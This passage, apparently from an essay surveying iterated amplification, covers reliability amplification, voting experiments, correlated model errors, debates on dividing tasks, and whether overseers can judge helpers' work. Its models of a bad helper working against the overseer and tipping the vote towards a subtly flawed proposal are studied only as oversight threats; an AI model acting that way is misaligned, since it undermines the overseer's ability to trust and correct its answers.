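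The bundles worked only if their errors stayed independent, so the design shuffled the wires between stages to keep copies of a single fault from all reaching the same voting device. Von Neumann also called it unrealistic to assume that a part always fails with the same probability, since that probability may depend on the inputs and change over time.

### Reliability amplification

In 2016 Christiano proposed reliability amplification, a counterpart for agents that deliberate, which combines copies of a policy that usually works into one that fails less often. He considered it necessary for any scheme in which each system imitates the one before, because one bad agent can spoil an answer that draws on many. Without it, even a tiny initial failure rate could approach 100 per cent after a few rounds of amplification.

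In Christiano's model, each newly drawn agent is sound with probability 1 − ε and works against the overseer with probability ε. A sound agent is sound on every question. Reliability amplification does not protect against questions that make nearly every copy fail, which Christiano treated as a separate problem called security amplification.

The procedure draws three agents and lets them talk. Each agent proposes an action and then marks which of the three proposals it approves of. The system takes the proposal with the most approvals, choosing at random if there is a tie. If two of the agents are bad, Christiano gives the case up as lost, but this is rare when ε is small. What matters is the case with one bad agent, which comes up with a probability of about 3ε. Let *q* be the chance that the bad agent's proposal wins in that case. The procedure then fails with probability

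3*q*ε + 3ε²,

leaving out smaller terms. If the sound agents cannot recognise a good proposal at all, *q* is one third and the three agents are no better than one. If they always recognise it, *q* is zero and the failure rate is nearly the same as for a majority vote. With ε at 1 per cent and *q* at one tenth, the failure rate falls to about 0.3 per cent.

A machine that votes on a sum only has to count matching answers, because a sum has one correct answer, but a question about transit policy may have many acceptable ones. Christiano's example is an agent that picks at random among 99 good answers and one bad one. Three such agents will nearly always give three different answers, and if the sound agents have no way to agree on a good answer, no procedure can bring the failure rate below 1 per cent.

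The agents also have to work out plans together, because one agent's first action may make sense only as part of a plan that the other two do not have. If the group adopts that action and the agent later fails, the others cannot continue its plan. The shared plan therefore needs enough detail that any of them could continue it.

Christiano also had to assume that the agents are about equally able. If a bad agent is much cleverer than the other two, it may be unable to get its own proposal adopted, but it can tip the choice between their proposals towards the one with a flaw they can't see.

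Finally, the agents have less time to think, because they now spend part of a fixed day arguing and criticising one another's proposals. Christiano was unsure whether anything could make up for this. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) gives a simplified model of a related choice, between many short independent attempts and one long one. In one of its examples, an agent's failure rate falls from 30 per cent towards a minimum of 8 per cent as it gets more time. Voting over short attempts can't remove the failures they share, so with a large enough budget it beats the single long attempt if shared failures occur in fewer than 8 per cent of cases.

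### When reliability can keep up with capability

Reliability amplification gives up some capability to gain reliability, and capability amplification does the reverse. Christiano asked when an overseer could alternate them and come out ahead on both. His condition uses four quantities:

- Δ′ is the capability that one step of capability amplification adds.
- R′ is the factor by which that step multiplies the failure rate.
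- Δ is the capability that one step of reliability amplification costs.
- R is the factor by which that step divides the failure rate.

After *m* capability steps and *n* reliability steps, the failure rate has changed by a factor of R′^*m*/R^*n*. It has not risen if *n* log R is at least *m* log R′, that is, if *n*/*m* is at least log R′/log R. Capability has changed by *m*Δ′ − *n*Δ, which is a gain if *n*/*m* is less than Δ′/Δ. Some ratio of steps satisfies both requirements exactly when log R′/log R is less than Δ′/Δ, or

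Δ′/log R′ > Δ/log R.

The left side is the capability gained per unit of reliability lost, and the right side is the capability given up to regain a unit of reliability.

For example, a capability step might add three levels of ability and make failure ten times as likely, while a reliability step removes one level. If one of the three agents is bad, its proposal might win one time in fifteen, so *q* = 1/15. For small ε, R is then about 1/(3*q*), or 5, and each reliability step divides the failure rate by about 5. With logarithms to base 10, the left side of the condition is 3/1 = 3 and the right side is 1/0.70 ≈ 1.4, so the condition holds. Two capability steps followed by three reliability steps add six levels and remove three, and they multiply the failure rate by about 100/125, or 0.8. The overseer can repeat this cycle as long as these figures stay the same.

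Suppose the bad proposal wins two times in nine and everything else is unchanged. The agents still do better than chance, which would let it win one time in three, but R is only 1.5. The right side is now 1/0.18 = 5.7, so the condition fails. The overseer needs six reliability steps to offset the extra failures from one capability step, giving up six levels to protect a gain of three. If the overseer takes only two, each cycle adds one level and makes failure 4.4 times as likely. A failure rate that starts at one in a thousand reaches 39 per cent after four cycles. Starting from one in a million would allow only four or five more levels.

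More money does not help in the second case, because further rounds make failure more likely and further checks use up more capability than they protect. The reliability problem has therefore become a capability limit. The two cases differ only in how often the agents recognise a bad proposal. With these figures, the agents have to keep a bad proposal's chance of winning below about 15 per cent. A longer working day might reduce Δ, the capability lost to arguing, in which case the same shortfall would count as a cost limit.

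The condition is much easier to meet if sound agents always recognise a bad proposal. The failure rate then falls from ε to about 3ε², so R gets larger as ε gets smaller. If ε is one in a thousand, R is about 333, and a reliability step could use up seven levels and still be worthwhile. Christiano expected recognition to be imperfect in general, so each step would improve reliability by some constant factor. He thought the condition was quite plausible but by no means certain.

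### A million steps without an error

Meyerson and colleagues tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player has to move a stack of disks of different sizes onto the third of three pegs, moving one disk at a time and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, language models that wrote out the whole solution solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but almost always failed with more.

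The researchers used each call to gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, for a single move. The call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. The system accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of every other answer. It discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), because these often came from confused reasoning. The system completed the puzzle without an error. The model's error rate was roughly one in a thousand, so a run without voting would have contained about a thousand mistakes. If errors at that rate are independent, the formula implies that a run with this voting rule has about a 99.9 per cent chance of success.

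Meyerson and colleagues supplied the steps and the strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model had to move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it had to make the only legal move that left the smallest disk alone. Every step then has one right answer, so the voters have no plans to reconcile. The experiment is good evidence that redundancy works once somebody has divided a task into steps that a model nearly always gets right. It does not show whether the models could have found the division themselves. In a small follow-up the models did the dividing, though on multiplication, which has a textbook method for splitting it up. Copies voted on how to split each problem as well as on the answers. With enough votes they solved all the problems with five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent of those with six-digit numbers.

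Even in the puzzle, some errors were not independent. In a trial that ran the same 10,000 steps twice, the model got no step wrong both times. But in the full run, before the filter removed long and badly formatted answers, the first two votes were both wrong on many more steps than the one or two that independent errors would produce. One step took 18 votes before the right move won. In the wrong answers that the researchers printed for that step, the model mistook the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. If that misreading had been the more common response, extra votes would have confirmed it, and a single wrong move would have spoiled the run.

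### How often language models err together

In IDA every helper in a round is the same model, so the most relevant evidence comes from asking one model the same thing repeatedly. In one encouraging case, *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports that voting over several attempts raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. According to the paper, the errors were closer to independent than to fully shared, and voting works well when a model makes mistakes at different points in each attempt.

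Redundancy works much less well when the mistake comes from how the model interprets the question. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to predict how individual voters would vote. Claude gave the same prediction in all five runs for more than 99 per cent of voters, and Llama did so for 84 to 90 per cent. For the groups the models represented worst, five runs were statistically no better than one.

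Collman's scientific community would try different approaches instead of repeating one. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) provides some evidence on whether this helps models that plan a sequence of tool calls. With Qwen3.5-9B, the same wrong plan won the vote again in 24 of 25 cases when the researchers repeated the run, and in 14 of 15 when they switched to another way of generating plans. With GPT-4o-mini, the same wrong plan won after the switch in only 5 of 22 cases. Changing the approach can therefore keep the same error from recurring, but a developer has to measure whether it does so for a given model.

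Using different models is another way to get variety, but the benefit is limited because models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied pairs of models that had both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, such pairs chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. This is a problem for a scheme that relies on better helpers in each round, since better helpers may also make more similar mistakes.

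Other researchers have expressed the overlap as a number of independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one contradicts the other, and compared the judgments with the majority opinion of 100 people. If the average correlation between the errors of two judges is φ, then *k* judges are worth

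*k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

independent ones. With nine judges and φ = 0.39, this is 2.2, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 2.6. The panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, when independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94 per cent. The best single judge scored 71.8 per cent, and on two further sets of questions the best judge beat the panel. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were worth about 3.5 votes, and the best panels mixed leading models with open-weight ones, whose files anyone can download.

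Questions that every model gets wrong are better evidence of an error floor than a low count of effective votes, which may only mean that voting removes errors more slowly. Kohli found 51 such questions among 1,000, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. If every model failed on the same share of a task's decisions, a chain of ten decisions would include at least one such failure 41 per cent of the time. People may also disagree on some of the 51 questions, in which case the models' shared answer may be defensible. This is less likely for exam questions. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models failed on 160 of some 12,000 exam questions, or 1.3 per cent, which is close to the shared error rate in the worked example.

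But at least one voter may have the right answer on most questions that a vote gets wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gives figures for fifteen models. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, and a majority vote scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent. Yet at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions. A judge who could always pick the right answer would score 14 percentage points higher than the vote with no further attempts.

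## Checking that the task can be divided

Redundancy enabled a model to complete a million-step puzzle because researchers had already divided the puzzle into single moves. In recursive amplification, the overseer and each copy further down the tree must work out how to divide every new question they receive. If they divide a question badly, making ten attempts at each part will not correct the mistake, because all ten will answer the wrong subquestion.

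A poor division may still be usable. One participant in the debate over factoring proposed judging a division by the total cost of solving the problem that way, including the time people spend writing subquestions, reading long replies and repeating work in different branches. At one extreme, two helpers each calculate a very long number, and the overseer only has to compare them digit by digit. At the other, a helper works on a problem for an hour, writes down everything they have figured out and passes it to somebody else. The participant counted this as a division too, though probably an inefficient one. By that standard, most bad divisions create cost limits. They create a capability limit when the next helper cannot take in what they need to know in the time they have.

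### Scarce interfaces

Wentworth's case against factoring starts from everyday mismatches, such as the one between how a machine works and what its user wants. In *Interfaces as a Scarce Resource*, he calls anything that translates between two mismatched structures an "interface". He borrows an example from the designer Don Norman, whose refrigerator had one control for the freezer and another for the fresh food, but only one thermostat and one cooling mechanism. One control set the thermostat and the other set how much cold air went to each compartment, so turning either one changed both temperatures. Two helpers who each looked after one compartment would keep undoing each other's work, even though dividing the job by compartment seems obvious.

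The same thing happens between people. Wentworth once overheard a designer ask an engineer to move one part of a web page to the top and leave everything else where it was. The engineer said this would push everything else down. They argued for about half an hour. The designer's tools built pages from the bottom up and the engineer's built them from the top down, so the instruction meant something different to each of them.

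Wentworth infers that good interfaces are scarce from the high fees people pay for them. Lawyers, tax accountants and programmers earn these fees largely by translating what a client wants into the terms of a complicated system. In *Coordination as a Scarce Resource*, he makes the same argument about managers, entrepreneurs and investment bankers, who earn more when they coordinate more people. But high fees are evidence of a cost limit rather than a capability limit, because a client who pays a lawyer usually gets a contract. The fee would not limit a scheme with unlimited helpers.

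His case for a capability limit rests on another claim, that people find it hard to divide problems that nobody has divided before. He accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide work well, and he is more hopeful about mathematics than about anything that touches the real world. But he rejects factoring as the main strategy for aligning AI, because people would have to divide every subproblem, and then the subproblems of those. He thinks a single subproblem that they cannot divide is enough to ruin the result.

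Success on a large task depends heavily on having more than one chance to divide each subproblem. Suppose that people fail to divide a fraction *u* of subproblems, and that a task contains *n* of them. If the failures are independent, the chance of completing the whole task is (1 − *u*)^*n*. With *u* at 1 per cent, that is 37 per cent for a hundred subproblems and 0.004 per cent for a thousand. Suppose instead that three teams look for a division of each subproblem, as in Collman's scientific community, and only one needs to succeed. Even if each team fails 10 per cent of the time, all three fail together only once in a thousand, and a task with a hundred subproblems succeeds 90 per cent of the time. With only one such team, it would succeed about once in 38,000 attempts. As with voting, this works only if the teams fail for different reasons.

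Another commenter answered that people already build huge systems by dividing the work, such as chip factories with billions of components, the Linux kernel with its tens of millions of lines of code, and military operations with millions of personnel. These examples make it hard to believe that complexity alone prevents factoring. They are weaker evidence about a tree of people who each work for one day, because the engineers who divided up those systems had years to learn them.

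### Knowledge that has to meet in one head

When Wentworth returned to the subject in 2022, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, agreed with him, drawing on his experience on engineering teams. Byrnes grants that ten people can design a better and more complex device than any of them could alone. But on the teams he knew, all ten had to explain things to one another constantly, until their understanding of the task overlapped heavily. He thinks the project would collapse if they were replaced by a hundred people who each spent a tenth of the time on it, because nobody would understand their own part well enough to do it.

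At his last job he sketched algorithms, calculated the link budget (the gains and losses of signal strength between transmitter and receiver), read specifications for lasers and programmable chips, and worked out what the users needed. He did all of these jobs, though he was not the best person for each one, because the best solution to a laser problem is sometimes a different algorithm. A chip problem may also disappear once somebody notices that the users never needed the feature that caused it.

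In an amplification tree, one copy might receive the subquestion "which laser meets this specification?" and correctly reply that none does. The copy above could relax the specification only if it knew that changing the algorithm would make a weaker laser acceptable. The copy who knows about lasers can't point this out because it has never seen the algorithm, and the one who knows the algorithm has no reason to think about lasers. With five specialities there are ten pairs in which a problem on one side might have its solution on the other, and with twenty there are 190.

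Another critic compared factored work to a team meeting where each person presents a report and then leaves. In an ordinary meeting, someone who tried an idea last week and saw it fail can say so when a colleague suggests it. If that person has already left, nobody knows what to ask them.

Collman's version of HCH addresses this by having the person at the top forward a complex question whole to many teams instead of dividing it immediately. Each helper could follow references back to the questions above and ask what they meant, which would let helpers see the algorithm and the laser together. This reading would take time from the same fixed day as the work itself.

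Wentworth doubted that forwarding the whole question would be enough. He said that once somebody has put a problem into English, the wording is already a stand-in for what they want. Even when a boss describes a whole problem to software staff, without dividing it up, they often solve the wrong one. Optimists about HCH generally think language is a good enough interface. Byrnes's engineers had language too and still needed to talk constantly, so the optimists need a reason to expect that a limited exchange of messages would work as well as constant conversation.

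### Algebra in a day

In 2018 Yudkowsky asked Christiano how a tree of short-lived helpers could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks. He thought they could not, however many there were. In his example, each helper is a copy of a smart person who starts out knowing only arithmetic and stops after one day in total, by the end of which the copy could learn algebra.

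The method uses curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the network's error changes as its weights change. If the network has *n* weights, a full description of the curvature is a table of *n*² numbers, or a trillion for a network with a million weights. Hessian-free optimisation avoids writing out the table. Let *g*(*w*) be the list of slopes when the weights are *w*, let *v* be a direction in which to change them, and let *h* be a small number. The curvature along *v* is then roughly

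[*g*(*w* + *hv*) − *g*(*w*)] / *h*.

This requires calculating the slopes only twice, and a standard method for solving equations can find a good step from a series of such results.

A copy who knows only arithmetic could do the subtraction and the division. The hard part is thinking of the method. Somebody has to understand why curvature would help, see that the full table is too large to be practical, and know that the procedure for solving equations never needs the whole table. Yudkowsky chose the example because it has no simple metaphor. People can understand a second derivative as something like acceleration, but he thought no such picture would be good enough for an engineering design. He also doubted that a person without calculus would invent an adequate picture, even if one existed.

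He excluded in advance a solution in which the copies blindly follow written rules that together run an intelligent program, much as a person can follow rules for manipulating Chinese characters without knowing Chinese. Such a group might invent the method. But the copies would not understand what they were helping to build, so they could not tell whether it served good or bad ends, and their own good intentions would not affect the outcome. The task therefore has to be divided so that each person understands their part well enough to judge it.

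Christiano agreed that amplification does no better than letting a person think for an arbitrarily long time. He did not consider this a strong objection, because he expected that people would eventually reach good enough answers to the questions that matter, even if each person had only a short time. He thought the disagreement was about whether people can decompose cognitive work, and hoped to settle it by finding simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results and running the experiment. He would not use Hessian-free optimisation as a test task, because inventing new algorithms was far beyond the machine learning of 2018.

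Giving the copies a degree in mathematics would deal with the example, but some harder problem will still need a concept that takes a mathematician more than a day to learn. This is the same difficulty that cousin_it had raised about calculus. Christiano's hope requires that people can replace such a concept with a chain of smaller ones, each learnable within a day, but Yudkowsky objects that some concepts can't be replaced this way.

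More time for each copy would help, and Yudkowsky himself thought that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos could do good things. He thought the one-day limit came from training, because engineers could not collect enough examples if each took a month. A month per example takes thirty times as much human time as a day, which a developer might accept if learning time were the only obstacle.

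### Whether organisations are a fair comparison

Wentworth thinks that anyone who has worked at a technology company has already seen how badly people divide problems into parts. Another commenter objected that groups regularly achieve what individuals cannot. The commenter said that among companies backed by the start-up investor Y Combinator, sale value rises roughly in line with the number of employees, and nearly all those that sold for more than $100 million had more than a hundred employees. Wentworth suspected that companies hire more people because they are valuable, not the reverse, and mentioned that Instagram had about 13 employees when Facebook bought it for $1 billion. More importantly, he was asking whether a hundred people can do more in a month than one person when no individual does a very large part of the work, not whether they can do more at all, which is obvious. Company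 employees stay for years, so they are poor evidence about helpers who stay for only a day.

A third participant offered a rule of thumb, based on a handful of mostly programming projects, that a team's speed grows with roughly the square root of its size. A hundred people would then work ten times as fast as one, and 10,000 would work a hundred times as fast. If the rule held at every size, it would be a severe cost limit but not a capability limit, since adding people would always help.

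Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, questioned whether real organisations are a guide to HCH. Employees have different interests, even when most of them are consciously trying to help. Economists use these differences to explain why firms exist and why they are inefficient, and in their theory most of the inefficiencies would disappear if everyone wanted the same thing. Companies also have to limit the number of coordinators because people are expensive, whereas HCH can add more for free. Dai was quite sceptical of HCH, but thought that Wentworth had not explained why shared goals and unlimited free labour would not be enough.

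Wentworth answered that incentives also carry information. People learn from prices how much a resource is worth elsewhere, which they need to know even if they all have the same goal. He had worked at start-ups of about twenty people where nearly everyone was on the same side, and they still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter described a shared house during the early pandemic whose members trusted each other to report their exposure honestly but still spent hours each week negotiating rules. They saved most of that effort by letting people do as they liked and pay the house a dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of infection.

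Dai accepted the example but replied that detailed and costly work is no great problem for HCH because its labour is free. This is a fair reply about cost, since the housemates' hours of negotiation did produce rules and a tree of copies could put in those hours. To show a capability limit, Wentworth needs a case where more negotiation would not have produced a usable division.

He argued that if hiring extra coordinators kept helping, companies would hire them until they took up a large share of the budget. Most companies stop well before that, so he concluded that the returns diminish quickly. He acknowledged that managers might instead hire too few coordinators because new ones would compete with them for influence. Ought's *2018 12 31 progress update* (2018), from a research non-profit that tested factoring on people, suggests handing the coordination to the question-answering system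 as well. People would ask it, for example, what to show user 312 next. The extra labour is then free, but the system has to be good at deciding how to divide work, which is the ability in dispute.

Shah added that an organisation made up of copies of one AI model would have an advantage over real organisations, because a developer could work out an elaborate coordination procedure once and use it everywhere. Suppose the procedure takes 200 hours to learn. A company of 10,000 people would spend 2 million hours on training and would have to train each new employee. With copies of one model, 200 hours of training would be enough for all of them. Shah could picture a coalition of Rohin Shahs doing much better than one, if they had time to get used to a procedure and adapt it.

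Wentworth accepted this difference. He said that if the difference was supposed to make HCH work where institutions fail, it should be much more prominent in the proposals, and testing it on people should be a high priority. He also imagined a tree of John Wentworths and expected most of them to politely refuse to take part. He thought a small team of them would do far better than he does alone, and a whole society of them might do fine, but it would consist of many small teams working in person.

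Identical copies would avoid some of the failures Wentworth lists and make others worse. When American forces invaded Grenada in the 1980s, the army and the marines had incompatible radios. Copies of one person would all communicate in the same way. The designer and the engineer would also have understood each other if they had been the same person with the same tools. But in Wentworth's car dealership, the sales staff did not know which cars the marketing staff had advertised because the two departments rarely talked. The departments resemble two branches of a tree with no contact between them, and the sales staff would still not have known about the advertisements if everyone in both departments had been a copy of the same person.

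### Forty problems in ten-minute turns

Shlegeris, one of Christiano's co-authors on the 2018 amplification paper, proposed a game that would test factoring directly. The first player has ten minutes to work on a hard programming problem and write a message for the next player. New players take over in turn until someone solves it. He expected the slowdown to depend on the task. He thought ten-minute turns would less than double the time he took to build the visible part of an app, because that work often consists of small steps in an obvious order. He did not think any number of copies of himself could translate a complicated English sentence into idiomatic French this way, though he noted that the translation would take him a long time in any case.

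From September to November 2018, Ought ran a version of the game called Relay as a short exploratory project. The problems came from Project Euler, a website whose puzzles require mathematical insight and working code. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document of notes and a code editor, then handed both to someone new to the problem. The website checked the answers. One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per problem.

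The 103 programmers who volunteered started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them in total, and solved four. Many relays, however, stopped before anyone could have expected a solution. The 48 hours amount to 288 ten-minute turns, so the average problem received about seven turns, or 72 minutes of work, which is within the range that a single person would have needed. Fifteen of the 40 problems never got beyond five players.

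The organisers' breakdown of ten problems supports opposite conclusions, depending on whether one looks at the solved or the unsolved problems. The solved problems took about 1.1 to 2.3 times the estimated time for one person. If dividing work into ten-minute turns normally took this much extra time, it would be well within even Christiano's tenfold limit. But several unsolved problems had already used four to seven times the estimate, so their true multiplier is at least that high and may be infinite.

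The low ratios also come from a biased sample. A relay gets a ratio of 1.1 only by finishing early, so the solved problems will tend to be the ones that suited the format or happened to reach a strong player. A participant told Wentworth that the notes were mostly useless and that progress rarely accumulated. Eventually one person, usually the same one, would ignore the document and solve the whole problem in a single turn. In those cases, the relay was a way of finding a good enough programmer, not of dividing the problem. Four solutions in 288 turns is one for every 72, a rate that an occasional strong player could produce without anyone's notes.

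On a problem called Prize Strings, however, players quickly built on earlier players' work and reached the right answer. On another, thirteen attempts brought the answer to within one part in a hundred million, which the website still counted as wrong. One player remembered making the most progress when the notes contained a clear next step. For example, on a problem about prime numbers, somebody had written that the program needed a fast test for whether a number is prime, which the player could write in ten minutes without understanding the rest of the problem.

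The same player also sometimes opened a ten-page document with no clear next step, and used up the whole turn just reading it. A small model shows what this does to a relay. If each turn lasts *T* minutes and a player spends *c* minutes of it catching up and writing notes, the relay takes *T*/(*T* − *c*) times as much work as one person would:

| Minutes spent on handover | Ten-minute turns | Thirty-minute turns | Eight-hour turns |
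|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.03 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.2 | 1.01 |
| 9 | 10 | 1.4 | 1.02 |
| 15 | never finishes | 2 | 1.03 |

When turns last ten minutes, a five-minute handover adds mild overhead. Christiano thought a nine-minute handover made the task almost hopeless, and a ten-minute handover makes it impossible however many turns are used. With eight-hour turns, handovers of these lengths hardly matter.

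The notes also grow. Suppose that the first player has nothing to read and that each turn adds half a minute of reading for the next. After twenty turns, players spend all ten minutes reading. The minutes left for work add up to 105, so no such relay could finish a problem that takes one person two hours, however many players joined it. With thirty-minute turns, the limit is about fifteen hours. Tripling the turn raises the limit almost ninefold because each player has more time and more players can contribute before reading fills the whole turn. Players can also raise the limit by tidying the notes. In some relays they spent whole turns doing this and setting out next steps, and one reader of the results suggested that every few turns a player should do nothing else.

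Tidy notes would not have solved every problem. The longest relay went through 41 players, or almost seven hours of work, without fixing a mistake in one line of code. To find it, a player had to understand both the problem and the program, and ten minutes was too short for any of them to do that.

Shah had predicted much of this before anyone played. Shlegeris's original example was a Project Euler puzzle about cubes that he thought would take him about five hours. Shah expected the relay to take more than fifty times as long, or over 250 hours and 1,500 turns. Under his intuitive model, the group would never finish unless one player was an expert who could solve the whole puzzle in ten minutes, but he distrusted the model because players might develop clever strategies over time. He was more hopeful about a 45-minute problem, where he thought the fifth player might well ignore the first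 four, find the answer and leave the others to write the code. He has since said he would have been significantly more optimistic if each player had thirty minutes, even on harder problems.

A result that a defender of factoring predicted is at most weak evidence against his view, but defenders still need to say how long a turn must be. If ten minutes is too short and thirty may be enough for a small programming puzzle, the right length for a question about economic policy could be a day or several years, and we can't tell which from Relay.

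The organisers thought that inexperienced players were probably less efficient in relay than alone, and said "probably" because they had made no rigorous comparison. Players might improve with practice. Ben Goldhaber, who led the project, later said that he had learned little from it about the larger question, since the failures could have come from the choice of problems, the teams or the software. The relay also passed work along a chain, while HCH divides it into a tree. Each player inherited everything that earlier players had written, but a copy in HCH normally gets one small question and no history. In 2019 the organisation moved on to experiments with software that divided tasks into a tree.

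### When the division comes ready-made

Books are much easier to divide than programming puzzles. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. A program cut each book into passages, and the model summarised each passage. The program then joined the summaries and had the model summarise them, repeating this step until one short summary remained. Human trainers could judge the summary of a passage, or of several joined summaries, without reading the whole book.

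The researchers tested the method on 40 books published in 2020, averaging more than 100,000 words. People who had read the books rated the summaries out of seven. Of the best model's summaries, 5 per cent received a six, about the average for summaries written by people, and 15 per cent received a five. Many read more like a list of events than a coherent account. Dividing a book into passages makes this likely, because a model given only chapter two cannot connect a letter burned there to the murder it explains in chapter thirty.

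The pages were already in order, so nobody had to work out how to divide the task. Wentworth has complained that the successful papers in this area chose tasks that are easy to decompose and built the decomposition in by hand, and the complaint applies to this paper. The work is still useful evidence about the steps that follow a division. People could supervise the parts of a task that would have taken them many hours to check as a whole, and a model could combine the parts into something sensible. The work doesn't show whether the same people could divide a task that has no ready-made order.

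### One AI agent or several

AI agents are language models that use tools and act in several steps, and developers now often give a task to several of them. This allows controlled comparisons of a kind that would be very expensive with people. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by researchers at Google and MIT, compares a single agent with four ways of organising a team, using three families of models and 180 configurations in all. Every arrangement had the same tools and the same budget of tokens. The results depended heavily on the task:

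| Task | Result for teams, compared with one agent |
|---|---|
| Financial analysis, which agents can do in parallel | 81 per cent better with a central coordinator |
| Finding information on the web | 9 per cent better when agents talked to each other directly, and almost no gain with a central coordinator |
| Planning in which each step depends on the last | 39 to 70 per cent worse with every kind of team |

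In the financial tasks, different agents can examine revenue, costs and the market separately, and a coordinator can combine their findings. The planning tasks involve crafting objects in the game Minecraft, where each action changes what materials remain for the next. The agents had to use part of a fixed budget to tell one another about a situation that a single agent would have remembered. The Relay players had a similar problem. Teams also helped less when a single agent was already good at the task. Once that agent succeeded more than about 45 per cent of the time, adding others brought little gain or made results worse.

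A team of agents may outperform a single agent partly because it uses more tokens. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a lead agent with several assistants did 90 per cent better than a single agent on its internal research tasks. But its multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, while single agents used about four times as many. On a separate web-search test, the number of tokens alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. A single agent allowed as many tokens as the team might therefore have closed part of the gap.

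Neither comparison shows whether factoring has a capability limit. When every arrangement has the same token budget, a team that does 70 per cent worse may be losing only because coordination uses so many tokens, and might catch up with ten times as many. When the team uses more tokens than the single agent, a better score can show that the extra work helps, but not that dividing the task was responsible. Recursive amplification needs division to make it possible to do tasks that one helper could not do with any budget, so the useful experiment would raise the budgets of both the single agent and the team until their scores stopped improving.

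The agents also differ from the people in Wentworth's argument, so their results could overstate or understate what people can do. A model can read a long document in seconds, so handovers that would use up a person's ten minutes take it very little time, and success by a team of agents does not mean that a team of people could do the same. An agent may also plan poorly and divide a task badly where a careful person with a week to think would have found a good division. The results on the financial tasks are encouraging for a developer whose questions divide in the same way, but the planning results are a warning if they don't. Neither set of tasks shows how an overseer would divide a question whose structure nobody has worked out yet.

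## Checking that good work can be recognised

When helpers' answers disagree, the overseer has to decide which to believe. In the test on Colombian law, at least one of the fifteen models was right on nearly every question, but that would help only an overseer who could tell which one was right. Wentworth thinks that an overseer who lacks this ability cannot get it by delegating. He gave three arguments in the December 2021 exchange, and Collman replied to each.

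### Telling expertise from prestige

Suppose that two teams disagree about whether a bridge design is safe, and the overseer knows nothing about bridges. The overseer could ask somebody else which team to trust, but would have to know whom to ask. Wentworth's argument runs as follows:

1. In some fields, the overseer cannot tell real expertise from prestigious fakery.
2. A person who lacks the background to do this very probably also lacks the background to tell who can.
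3. To delegate the judgment, the overseer has to choose a delegate.
4. Therefore delegation does not solve the problem, however many helpers the overseer has.

Collman denies premise 1 for his intended overseer, a hand-picked team with carefully selected tools and a lot of data. The team could also rely on his scientific community to criticise doubtful answers. But every team is ignorant of something, and copies of a team have the same gaps in their knowledge, so premise 1 will be true of even a very good team in some fields.

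Premise 2 also has exceptions. People who know no medicine can see which surgeon's patients survive, and people who can't play chess can see who wins. An overseer can use results like these to choose a delegate without understanding the field. Wentworth's argument is strongest for tasks whose results arrive late or are hard to judge, as with the transit network, and those are also the tasks for which developers want amplification.

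Collman added that a fixed level of competence might be enough if nobody is trying to deceive the overseer. He agreed that an adversarial situation would be harder.

### A misunderstood question

Wentworth's next argument is about the person at the top of the tree:

1. The helpers work from the wording of the top-level question.
2. If the wording does not convey what the person at the top wants, the helpers may do everything correctly and still solve the wrong problem.
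3. A person further up can correct a misunderstanding lower down, but nobody is above the person at the top.
4. Therefore nothing in the tree corrects a misunderstanding of the top-level question.

Collman denies premise 3 because he thinks corrections can also come from the helpers below. Helpers who have the whole question and its context could ask about anything ambiguous at every step. For example, a helper who sees that "the best network" could mean the cheapest or the fastest would send the question back.

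This works for ambiguities that somebody notices. If everyone finds the same wrong reading obvious, nobody will ask. Wentworth gave an example from his own research, where he might want a formal definition of "knowledge" or "goal-directedness". Someone could easily produce a definition that fits the English word but not the concept he had in mind, or the use he had for it. Only he can see the mismatch, and he may not see it until he reads the definition.

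If the overseer sees that the helpers misread his question, he can reword the question and run the tree once more. The misreading becomes a capability limit when he can't detect it from the answer. For example, an overseer who reads only the summary of a thousand-page transit plan could approve it without noticing that it minimises the average journey time by cutting off the outlying districts.

### Questions that nobody asks

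The last argument is about mistakes of omission:

1. The scheme gives a good answer only if somebody in it asks all the crucial questions.
2. An observer can see that the scheme has left out a question only if the observer already knows the question.
3. Therefore watching the scheme gives no warning about questions that the observer does not know.
4. Therefore a team that cannot work out beforehand what it needs to ask should not expect to work it out by using the scheme.

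The team could ask its helpers to draw up a list of questions. Wentworth replied that the helpers would then need to know what to ask, and so would their own helpers. He asked where this ends and why the list should be complete when it does. He also complained that defenders answer each new problem by saying that the people in the tree can deal with it. He thought this amounted to a long list of unstated requirements, which somebody should write down before anyone relies on the scheme.

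Collman agreed that such a list exists and said it was the reason for putting people in the system. If developers could specify every requirement in advance, they probably wouldn't need the people. But he rejected the step to 4. Somebody had found remedies for the problems raised so far, and he was pretty confident that a very good team with a couple of weeks and access to HCH would find the same remedies or better ones. Wentworth thought this was roughly where they disagreed.

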